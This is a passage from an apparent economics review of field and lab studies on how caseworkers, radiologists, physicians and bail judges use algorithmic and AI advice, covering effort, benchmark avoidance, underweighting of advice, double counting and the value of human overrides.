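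Caseworkers gave more attention to people the algorithm predicted would find work quickly, the reverse of what the service had intended. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of job seekers with each outcome when the caseworker saw the prediction.

| Predicted unemployment | Second meeting within 30 days | In work within 3 months | In work within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days | +5.9 | +6.6 | +5.0 |
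| 91–180 days | −1.1 | −0.8 | +2.7 |
| Over 180 days | −1.5 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| All job seekers | +0.9 | +1.5 | +2.2 |

For early meetings and for work within three months, the effect was clearly larger for short predictions than for middling ones. The 12-month differences and all the averages in the bottom row could easily be due to chance.

In the experiment, caseworkers shifted effort between cases rather than reducing it overall. They held about as many early second meetings with the predictions as without them. The clearest reduction was among people whom both the caseworker and the algorithm expected to be unemployed for 91 to 180 days, whose chance of an early second meeting fell by 7 percentage points.

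The extra meetings probably do not explain all of the faster exits. For every 1,000 people with short predictions, about 59 more had an early second meeting and 66 more found work within three months. If the meetings were the only cause, each extra meeting would have to account for more than one extra exit. Caseworkers may have helped these people in ways the records do not capture, or chance may have inflated the estimate. Job seekers with short predictions also appear to have lowered the minimum wage they would accept, by about 360 francs a month, but this estimate is imprecise and comes from the 37% of cases with complete follow-up surveys. Arni and Körtner find no sign that the jobs paid less or ended sooner.

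Of four measures of caseworker behaviour, only early meetings responded clearly to the predictions. Caseworkers did not noticeably change how often they assigned people to training and other programmes, how many applications they required or how often they imposed sanctions. Testing four measures raises the chance that at least one shows a misleading pattern, and the p-value for meetings alone does not account for this.

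The algorithm also predicted very poorly, explaining less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own expectations explained 3.3%. The job seekers who got extra attention were therefore not much easier to place than those who got none. If the algorithm had been accurate, the same response would have taken help more directly from those who most needed it.

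### Avoiding a missed benchmark

Arni and Körtner attribute the caseworkers' response to what supervisors may learn from a prediction. Half the weight in the index used to assess Swiss employment offices is for how quickly people return to work. Supervisors discuss results with caseworkers, though caseworkers usually have no formal individual targets. Without a prediction, a caseworker can blame a long spell of unemployment on a difficult case. If the algorithm predicted 60 days and the job seeker is still unemployed after 150, that explanation is harder to believe.

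In their model, the supervisor expects each case to end within κ*p* days, where *p* is the prediction and κ a fixed multiple. The caseworker expects the job seeker to be out of work for *b* days without extra help, and effort *e* shortens this to *b*(1 − *e*). To meet the benchmark, she must exert at least

*e* = 1 − κ*p*/*b*

A shorter prediction therefore demands more effort. She will supply it only if the blame she avoids is worth the work.

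Suppose a caseworker expects a job seeker to be unemployed for 100 days, whatever the algorithm predicts. Each day he is unemployed lowers her payoff by 0.1, because she cares about him or about her record. Effort lowers it by 50*e*², and the blame for missing the benchmark lowers it by 10. Without a prediction, she chooses an effort of 0.10. If the supervisor uses the prediction as the benchmark (κ = 1), her choices are as follows.

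| Algorithm predicts | Effort needed to meet the benchmark | Effort she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 95 days | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 80 days | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 30 days | 0.70 | 0.10 |

She would meet the 95-day benchmark with her usual effort. The 80-day benchmark is demanding but within reach, so she doubles her effort. At 30 days, success would take so much work that she accepts the blame and goes back to her usual effort. In a second version of the model, luck also affects how long a job search takes. Her effort then changes more smoothly with the benchmark, and it is most valuable to her when she expects the case to end close to the benchmark.

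The model implies that caseworkers should respond most when they and the algorithm both expect a short spell. In that group, the chance of an early second meeting rose by about 13 percentage points. The other results fit the model less well. When the algorithm predicted a short spell, the chance did not rise if the caseworker expected a middling one, but rose by about 6 points if she expected a long one. It also rose by about 5.5 points when the caseworker expected a short spell and the algorithm predicted a middling one, although she should have been confident of meeting that benchmark without extra work. These groups are small, so some of the irregularities may be random.

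In the model, a caseworker chooses her effort on each case separately and has unlimited time, so the model can explain why some people get more attention but not why others get less. A real caseworker with a full calendar has to take the time for an extra meeting from other work, perhaps from the middling cases, where the number of meetings fell.

### Easy cases without the algorithm

A more familiar explanation is *cream-skimming*, in which workers concentrate on easy cases to improve their performance figures. Arni and Körtner reject it because caseworkers who did not see the predictions were no more likely to schedule an early second meeting with people they expected to find work quickly than with others. These caseworkers had the same targets and could act on their own expectations, so standard cream-skimming should have appeared among them too.

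This rules out a general habit of favouring easy cases, but a weaker form of cream-skimming remains possible. A caseworker may want easy successes but not trust her own judgement about who is easy. If the algorithm's prediction matches hers, she may become confident enough to act on her judgement. That would also produce the largest response where both predict a short spell, even if she had no fear of blame.

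The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it varied only whether the caseworker saw the prediction. Arni and Körtner assume that supervisors also saw the prediction when judging the results, but do not test this. A stronger experiment would show every prediction to the caseworker and randomly vary whether her supervisor could see it. If benchmark avoidance is the cause, the extra meetings should largely disappear when the supervisor cannot see the prediction.

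Arni and Körtner also did not observe which job seekers the caseworkers thought would benefit most from help. The service assumed that people at risk of long-term unemployment would benefit most. If early meetings do more for people who are nearly ready to start work, the shift in effort may have been less wasteful than it looks.

An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency suggests that a benchmark can change behaviour even if it carries little information about how difficult a case is. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report that giving analysts suggested completion dates for randomly chosen cases raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points. The dates may have worked as reminders rather than as standards the analysts feared missing. The increase also doesn't show whether analysts worked harder or just finished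 those cases first. In the same experiment, timely completion fell by 5 percentage points when an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases, so the managers' discretion had apparently been useful.

### Caseworkers in child protection

The closest evidence of a general fall in caseworkers' effort comes from child protection in the United States. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper, uses national data from 2010 to 2023 to compare agencies before and after they adopted algorithms to screen reports of maltreatment. After adoption, the number of investigations did not rise, but the share that confirmed maltreatment fell substantially. The paper interprets this as a sign that caseworkers under time pressure began to accept the algorithm's output by default and spent less time analysing cases.

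That would be effort crowd-out, but the evidence is indirect. Investigators who rush could miss signs of abuse and confirm fewer cases, but the confirmation rate would also fall if agencies investigated different families or required stronger proof. The agencies chose when to adopt an algorithm, so other changes they made at the same time could have contributed. Records of home visits, interviews and hours per case would be a much better test.

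A randomised trial suggests that algorithmic support can help professionals direct their effort better. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial of 4,681 cases in which child protection workers had real-time algorithmic support when deciding which reports to investigate. Workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the predictions, and hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. An earlier abstract of the paper (2025) adds that workers became better at scrutinising complementary information. This is hard to reconcile with a general loss of attention, though neither abstract reports the time spent on each case.

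The other trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors themselves received an algorithm's risk score alongside the usual case records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. These results describe decisions and outcomes rather than effort.

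The results may differ from those in Fribourg because different failures attract blame. If a caseworker closes the case of a child with a very high risk score and the child is then harmed, her decision is hard to excuse, so fear of blame leads her to focus on the cases that most need attention. In an employment office, the hardest failure to excuse may be when a job seeker who was expected to find work easily stays unemployed. This remains a hypothesis because none of these studies measured how much blame people expected.

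Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions show that they also have to justify disagreeing with a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much emphasis on historical data and certain risk factors. Such explanations can be sound, since caseworkers may know that a family's situation has changed, but they can also be a convenient defense of a decision already made.

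### When others can see who relies on AI

The Kentucky judges may have followed recommendations because this protected them. But following advice too often can make a professional look dispensable or unsure of herself. To test whether this concern changes behaviour, Almog (2025, *Barriers to AI Adoption*) hired 450 workers on Upwork, an online freelancing platform, to categorise 50 blurred images each.

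For each image, workers chose one of 16 categories, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their answer. Almog told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. He paid them $10 and used scores from a human-resources specialist to help choose the 30% who were offered a second job at double the pay. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, she also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what she would see and that she had instructions to judge them only on their likely accuracy in the second job.

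| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible put in slightly more effort, spending about 2 seconds (roughly 10%) longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They accepted fewer recommendations without getting better at choosing which to accept, and each switch they avoided reduced their number of right answers by about 0.6 on average. Workers in both groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation, so visibility worsened an existing tendency to give recommendations too little weight.

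In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches whenever the AI is more likely to be right than she is. If the evaluator penalises switching, she switches only when her confidence is below

κ − λ

where κ now stands for the AI's accuracy and λ for the penalty per switch, measured in right answers. Almog estimated such a penalty by asking rehired workers to rate one another. They gained from choosing accurate partners, yet they penalised three additional switches slightly more than one wrong answer, which makes λ a little over one third. If a worker expected the same penalty from the specialist, she would keep her own answer whenever she was more than about 52% sure of it, even though the AI was right 85% of the time.

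Workers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves more than looking lazy. Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When they believed the feedback would also disclose their relative use of AI, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. In half of the cases where the specialist could see workers' reliance on the AI, Almog also told the workers that he had assured her of their strong record on the platform, but this did not remove the effect.

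People also used AI less when they risked only embarrassment. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) recruited 220 people for a similar task and told them all they would join a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half were also told that the caller would review how often they had used the AI. The call could not affect their pay, but this group switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

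These tasks are simpler than professional work, and the participants had no patients or clients. Doctors and judges might care less about how they look when someone's health or freedom depends on the decision, or they might care more because colleagues will remember their choices. Almog cites research by Angelova and others in which judges used recommendations differently under greater public scrutiny. But the scrutiny increased as re-election approached, so the research does not isolate the effect of concern about appearances.

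The experiments suggest that employers should be careful about using acceptance rates to catch people who approve everything. Staff can lower their rate by checking more carefully, but rejecting good advice also lowers it and takes less work. The freelancers were more accurate when the specialist saw only their results. If a hospital cannot observe the accuracy of ordinary decisions, planting errors would test its radiologists' checking better than measuring how often they agree with the AI.

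## What clinicians do when they have AI advice

Chest X-rays are a good setting for studying reduced effort because the AI examines the same image as the radiologist and often interprets it more accurately. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists an AI's predictions for some patients but not others, and recorded how long each reading took and how accurate it was.

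### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues used 324 old cases from Stanford University's health system. The AI was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image to estimate the probability of each condition it could detect. Radiologists usually also have a *clinical history*, which includes the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and, separately, whether they saw the history.

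Most participants (159) read 60 patient cases each, 15 under each of the four combinations. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read the same 60 cases under all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The participants estimated the probability of each condition and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

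Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists also judged every case. A condition counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. A radiologist's error is the distance between the probability she gave and the specialists' verdict, which is 1 for present and 0 for absent. The table covers the two broad types of abnormality used in the main analysis.

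| | Neither AI nor history | Effect of AI predictions | Effect of clinical history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the specialists' verdict | 0.226 | +0.003 | −0.009 |
| Distance from the AI's probability | 0.212 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Seconds per patient | 154 | +5.9 | +8.1 |

Seeing the patient's history made the radiologists about 4% more accurate, so they could use information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. They did respond to the predictions, moving their probability estimates nearly a fifth of the way towards the AI's.

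The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction brought radiologists' assessments closer to the specialists' when the predicted probability of a condition was very low, but moved them further away when it was in the middle of the range.

### Why reduced effort does not explain the result

The radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI, and the margin of error (1 to 11 seconds longer) excludes a fall in reading time. They could have saved effort by copying the AI, which would have let all of them finish sooner and made most of them more accurate. Most also had a financial reason to work quickly, because the remote-reading companies that supplied them paid a fixed amount per case.

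The radiologists' errors also do not fit this explanation. The AI's advice made their decisions worse when its predictions were uncertain, which is when the acceptance condition gives a radiologist the least reason to rely on it.

In two of the three designs, the researchers offered some radiologists a chance to win $120, and the chance rose with their accuracy. If they had been holding back effort, the bonus should have made them slower or more accurate, but it had no detectable effect on speed or accuracy. The incentive was weak, though, because $120 over 60 patients is $2 per patient, and reading one case more carefully would hardly have changed anyone's chance of winning.

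The participants do not seem to have been careless in general. When they had the history but not the AI, they disagreed with the specialists in about 19% of judgements, the same share as the radiologists who originally reported on these patients.

The extra 6 seconds includes the time radiologists needed to read the AI's probabilities. If that took 10 seconds, for example, they spent 4 seconds less on everything else. Total time is therefore not enough to tell whether they looked at the X-ray for as long as before, though eye tracking could measure this.

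### Underweighting and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a formula for how a radiologist combines the AI's output with her own opinion. It uses odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(her own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the condition is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined the AI's evidence with her own opinion perfectly would give each a weight of 1 (*b* = *d* = 1), with the strength of the evidence adjusted for what she already knew. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion, so AI evidence that should have doubled the odds raised them by only about 20%.

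The harm to decisions came from correlation neglect, which means counting the same evidence twice. Underweighting good advice loses some of its benefit, but cannot by itself make decisions worse than they would be without the AI. If *d* is 1 and *b* is too small, the radiologist adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but not far enough.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 40% likely, then sees that the AI's probability is 30%. The specialists found these conditions in about 15% of cases, so taken alone, the AI's 30% is evidence of disease. With the estimated weights, she raises her probability to about 47%, although the AI's was lower than hers. In the data, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, while correct reasoning would have lowered them.

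These estimates describe a typical participant, but 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. The formula also describes behaviour without showing what caused it. Working out how far two opinions overlap is hard mental work, and some participants may have chosen not to do it. Neither the timer nor a small bonus would be likely to reveal that kind of reduced effort.

### Embolism scans in daily practice

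*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows radiologists in a large US hospital system who, unlike participants in an experiment, had patients waiting for their reports. It covers 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read between 2012 and 2024 for signs of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. Eight sites introduced the AI at different times from August 2019 to July 2022. When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the worklist and displayed an orange alert with the suspicious area marked.

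Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of the cases it flagged and 97% of those it did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer that radiologists accept negative results more readily than positive ones. But agreement on negative results would be high anyway, because only about 10% of scans led to a diagnosis of embolism. A radiologist who ignored the AI and diagnosed embolism in a random 10% of patients would agree with 90% of its negative results and only 10% of its flags. Against that baseline, the 84% agreement on flagged scans is more striking than the 97% agreement on the others.

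Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned from later outcomes that the flags were usually right. They may also have stopped examining them closely, developed automation bias or worried about liability for a missed clot. Choosing between these explanations would require an independent reading of the disputed scans. Follow-up scans are a poor substitute, because fewer than 4% of patients had one within 30 days and treatment could have dissolved a clot in the meantime.

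The study provides little evidence about effort. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the AI was introduced and 3.72 hours afterwards. This includes waiting for the scanner and for a radiologist, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues sometimes call it reading time. If every radiologist had cut their reading time from 10 minutes to 5, the average would have fallen by only about 0.08 hours. The AI's supplier provided more precise timestamps, but they don't cover the period before the AI was introduced.

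The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. But the number of radiologists reading these scans fell from 309 to 187, so staffing changes, rather than faster work, may explain much of the increase.

Patients' death rates stayed about the same, which is reassuring, but death rates are not a sensitive test of care. More than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of treated patients. If less careful reading led to one more missed embolism in every 200 scans, the death rate would rise by roughly 0.1 percentage points. About 5% of patients died within 30 days, and with some 42,000 patients in each period, chance could move that rate by about 0.3 points.

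The software also recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over the image in which the AI had found a clot. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of the flags agreed with 91% of them, while those who did it rarely and those who did it most each agreed with 81%. If radiologists were approving flags without checking them, those who rarely looked at the AI's evidence should have agreed most often, but they did not. They may not have needed to look because they had already found the clot themselves. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so she was usually already reading it when the AI's advice came.

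Radiologists rejected 18.5% of AI flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts. Tiredness is expected to make people accept more flags, through either reduced effort or automation bias, but the difference could be due to chance.

### Time spent with a chatbot

A chatbot can take up a doctor's time as well as save it, because the doctor has to type a question and read the answer, whereas a radiologist's AI delivers its output unasked. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a chatbot and some with only their usual resources. A typical case took 9 minutes, and after statistical adjustment, physicians with the chatbot spent 82 seconds less per case. The margin of error runs from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more, so the trial does not establish that the chatbot saved time.

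Physicians who had the chatbot had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. As with the X-rays, physicians who had it could have scored well with little effort by copying its answers. Their small gain suggests that they gave it too little weight or did not ask it the right questions.

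In a later trial, 92 physicians decided how to manage the care of patients described in written cases. In *Better Together*, a press release about the trial, the Boston hospital Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (2025) reports that physicians with a chatbot spent more time on each case and made safer decisions. They took about two minutes longer (uncertainty range 17 to 221 seconds) and scored 6.5 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from additional thought, because some of the extra time must have been spent typing and reading, and the physicians with the chatbot scored close to the chatbot alone.

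### Health workers in Kano

In these chatbot trials, experts graded written answers about patients described on paper. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The advice went to 21 community health workers, who have three years of training and often treat patients where no doctor is available.

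Each health worker examined a patient and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The LLM commented on the draft, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards the physician graded both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia. The trial covered 660 visits, but the grading results use only 491 because a software error initially caused the unassisted plan to always appear first.

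After receiving the advice, the health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%, and most said the feedback was helpful. The physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. With the advice, the workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions, and they did not detect significantly more illness.

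Three academic physicians, who read the notes for some of the patients but had not seen the patients themselves, rated the assisted plans higher. The LLM apparently improved the writing of the plans more than the care patients would have received under them. Judged from records alone, the LLM would therefore have looked successful. AI can make careless work look thorough, so hospitals that audit decisions by reviewing files may misjudge the quality of those decisions.

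The LLM made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

This pattern could arise because the workers accepted recommendations without checking them, or because they checked carefully but lacked the knowledge to judge them. The second explanation is plausible, since the workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. They also knew that their plans would not affect anyone's treatment, which may have reduced their effort with or without the LLM.

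The trial cannot show whether AI reduces the work people do before a decision. Every worker had to finish a plan before seeing any advice and knew that advice would follow. Detecting such a reduction would require a comparison group that expected no advice.

That earlier work limits what the advice can achieve, because the LLM had only what the health worker had written down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded instead, its feedback improved, but it closed only a small part of the gap between the two plans. A worker who asks fewer questions because an AI will review her plan would leave both herself and the AI with less information.

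### Danish doctors and an unfamiliar test

Clinicians may also underuse AI simply because it is AI. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 primary care physicians in Denmark six written cases of suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection before and after seeing a test result. Some saw the result of a familiar dipstick test, while the others saw a hypothetical AI's prediction of what a laboratory would find.

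All the physicians learned that their test was positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones. The dipstick changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points, and the AI changed them by 10.9, which is 41% less. About 34% of the physicians with the AI hardly changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick.

On average, non-users believed that real dipsticks were slightly less accurate than the figures in the experiment, so the AI should have looked like an improvement. They tended to be sceptical of the AI and concerned about its lack of transparency. Their clinics used less technology, but their prescribing and quality of care were similar to users'.

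Physicians had a good reason to discount the AI. It drew on the patient's medical history, some of which they had just read, so its result might have contained less new information than a dipstick with the same accuracy. But they made little allowance for overlap when they were explicitly told about it. In three further cases, they saw a dipstick and an AI result together, and some learned that the AI had already used the dipstick result, which made the dipstick largely redundant. These physicians changed their estimates almost as much as those who believed the two results were independent, so they counted the same evidence twice, as the radiologists had.

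They also misread negative results from the AI. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result from this test should raise the probability to 67%, and a negative one should lower it to 25%. The negative result is more informative because the test misses few infections but raises many false alarms. The physicians accounted for this with the dipstick, but with the AI they treated a negative result as no more informative than a positive one, which would lower this patient's probability only to 33%. They therefore prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

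The physicians do not seem to have been trying to save effort. Both results appeared on the screen automatically, so ignoring the AI saved only the work of interpreting one line. Understanding an unfamiliar tool does take effort, and many physicians said they did not know how this one turned data into a diagnosis. They received a fixed 500 kroner (about $78), so they had no financial reason to find out. Training would help them understand the tool, and it would also help with the misread negatives.

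### When the advice is wrong

In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, researchers describe how people with and without medical training responded to an AI's errors when they diagnosed skin diseases from images. Participants saw the AI's prediction alone or with an explanation, such as similar images, a heat map or a written rationale from an LLM.

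The AI made both primary care clinicians and people without medical training more accurate overall. Those without training improved mainly because they deferred to the AI, and they trusted the LLM's rationale whether it was right or wrong. People who had performed worst without the AI deferred to it most. Clinicians were much better at recognising its mistakes. One of the researchers suggests that clinicians compare the AI's advice with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while others use its explanation to form an opinion.

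People with little skill may defer heavily to AI advice without being lazy. Under the acceptance condition, someone who is unlikely to be right unaided has a lower threshold for accepting advice, even if checking it takes no effort. An untrained person who follows a good AI is behaving sensibly on average, but she will also follow it when it is wrong.

The two groups are not fully comparable because they did different tasks. The untrained participants decided whether a mole was cancerous, while the clinicians had the harder job of listing possible skin diseases. Bad advice can mislead clinicians too, and it made radiologists less accurate in the earlier mammogram experiment. Mammograms are more ambiguous than many skin conditions, and a radiologist without a firm opinion is easier to mislead.

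### Colonoscopy after AI

Relying on AI might also affect how clinicians work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. It compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after.

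The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. This share fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for the drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

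The study was observational and had no comparison centres that never adopted AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those performed with AI, and busier doctors may inspect the bowel less carefully. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the old unaided rate. If the only change had been that doctors were worse without AI, one would expect the rate with AI to be at least as high as the old rate. Either the doctors' performance had fallen by more than the AI could make up for, or the patients or working conditions were different.

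Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to lose such a practiced skill. A habit of waiting for the software to mark a polyp could form much faster. The doctors might then scan the screen less actively on days without AI, although they could still find the polyps if they tried.

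Budzyń and colleagues observed doctors without the aid but did not give them extra reason to try, which the test for deskilling described earlier requires. In a follow-up, researchers could tell some doctors that a colleague would review the video of their unaided procedures, and could measure how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. If those doctors immediately returned to their old detection rate, that would point to reduced effort or attention rather than lost skill.

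### Reduced effort or misused information

The table separates what the studies found about effort from what they found about the use of advice.

| | Did effort fall? | Did clinicians misuse the advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | No sign; readings took 4% longer | Yes, by underweighting and double counting |
| Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues | Unknown; no comparable reading times before AI | Unknown; no independent diagnosis |
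| *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* | Unclear; possibly faster | Probably; the chatbot alone did better |
| Beth Israel Deaconess | No sign; cases took two minutes longer | No clear sign |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, by barely separating good advice from bad |
| Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich | Not tested | Yes, by underweighting and double counting |
| Zewe | Not tested | Untrained people did; clinicians mostly did not |
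| Budzyń and colleagues | Possible, as is lost skill | Not applicable; procedures without AI |

None of these studies shows that AI causes clinicians to put in less effort, but several show clinicians misusing information they had. Training those clinicians in what the AI already takes into account would probably help more than a larger reward for checking.

However, the experiments were much better suited to detecting misuse than moral hazard. The Danish physicians received the test result whether they wanted it or not, and the radiologists either had the history on their screens or had no access to it. Nobody had to phone a referring doctor, order another scan or call a patient back. In a hospital, those steps take the most effort and are the easiest to skip once an AI has given an answer.

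## What professionals add when they override an algorithm

Phoning a referring doctor or ordering another scan is worth the effort only if it sometimes leads to a better decision than the algorithm's. Where the algorithm recommends an action, professionals can improve on the recommendation only by overriding it, because following it produces the same decision. Researchers can therefore estimate what professionals contribute by checking whether their overrides turn out better than the recommendations they replaced.

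### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail decisions show why it is difficult to tell whether overrides improve on the algorithm. If a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have detained, the court later learns whether he missed a hearing or was arrested again. But if she detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what he would have done, so she could detain many people needlessly without the mistakes being visible.

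Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoid this problem by using the court's rota. In the large mid-Atlantic US city they studied, judges were assigned to defendants almost at random, given the time of arrest. All the judges therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and the lenient judges' cases show roughly what people detained by stricter judges would have done if they had been released.

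Suppose a judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 17% of those she releases go on to miss court or be rearrested. The algorithm would have released the 80% with the lowest risk scores, some of whom she detained. Among defendants with those low scores, one of her colleagues releases 85%, of whom 13% misbehave, and another releases 95%, of whom 14% misbehave. Extending the line through these two points to a release rate of 100% gives 14.5%, which is the estimated misconduct rate if everyone with a low score had gone free. The effect of the first judge's discretion is

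misconduct among those she releases − misconduct among those the algorithm would release = 17% − 14.5% = 2.5 percentage points

The comparison holds the release rate constant because a strict judge would otherwise look skilled merely for releasing only the safest defendants.

The method assumes that the line continues straight into the range where few or no judges have released everyone. Without that assumption, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the detained defendants would all have behaved or all have misbehaved.

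### Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54% of the detention recommendations and 12% of the release recommendations.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had more misconduct among the people they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Even a judge in the 90% may have made many good overrides. The estimate hardly changes under other ways of extending the line, or when more serious offences count for more. They repeat it in the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

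A more surprising claim is that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. This is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%. The judges released about 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. An estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if the judges had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, which would mean the judges detained safer people than they released. But an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% changes the 9% by about six points, and the true rate among detained defendants could be as high as 20%.

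### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to pick out the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues compare the judges who almost certainly did worse than the algorithm with all the others, who had a reasonable chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and had similar experience and political affiliations. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and no other background clearly mattered.

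Both groups also responded similarly to the facts the algorithm used, such as prior arrests, but they differed in how they used private information. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people despite warnings from court staff that did predict misconduct.

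The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to irrelevant news. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, but the better judges' rate did not measurably change. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put less weight on demographic facts such as race and more on mental health, addiction and money.

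Part of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set for defendants' release. They were about 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, such as treatment. If these measures prevent misconduct, the judges reduced it without being better at predicting who was dangerous. A court could attach the same conditions to releases that the algorithm recommends.

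The study provides little evidence about what judges could add if they worked harder. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. The poor results therefore apply to overrides based on a quick reading of that report. A judge who had phoned the defendant's employer might have done better.

### Swedish caseworkers with two goals

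The law gave these judges a single goal, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, so with a perfect prediction of misconduct they would have known whom to detain. In other jobs, even a perfect prediction can lead to the wrong decision. Sweden's public employment service aims to help the people most likely to stay unemployed, but also to put its programmes where they raise employment most. Its algorithm predicts each job seeker's chance of finding work and recommends programmes, such as coaching or training, for those with the poorest prospects. If coaching does more for someone with middling prospects, a caseworker could improve on the recommendation by offering it to that person instead.

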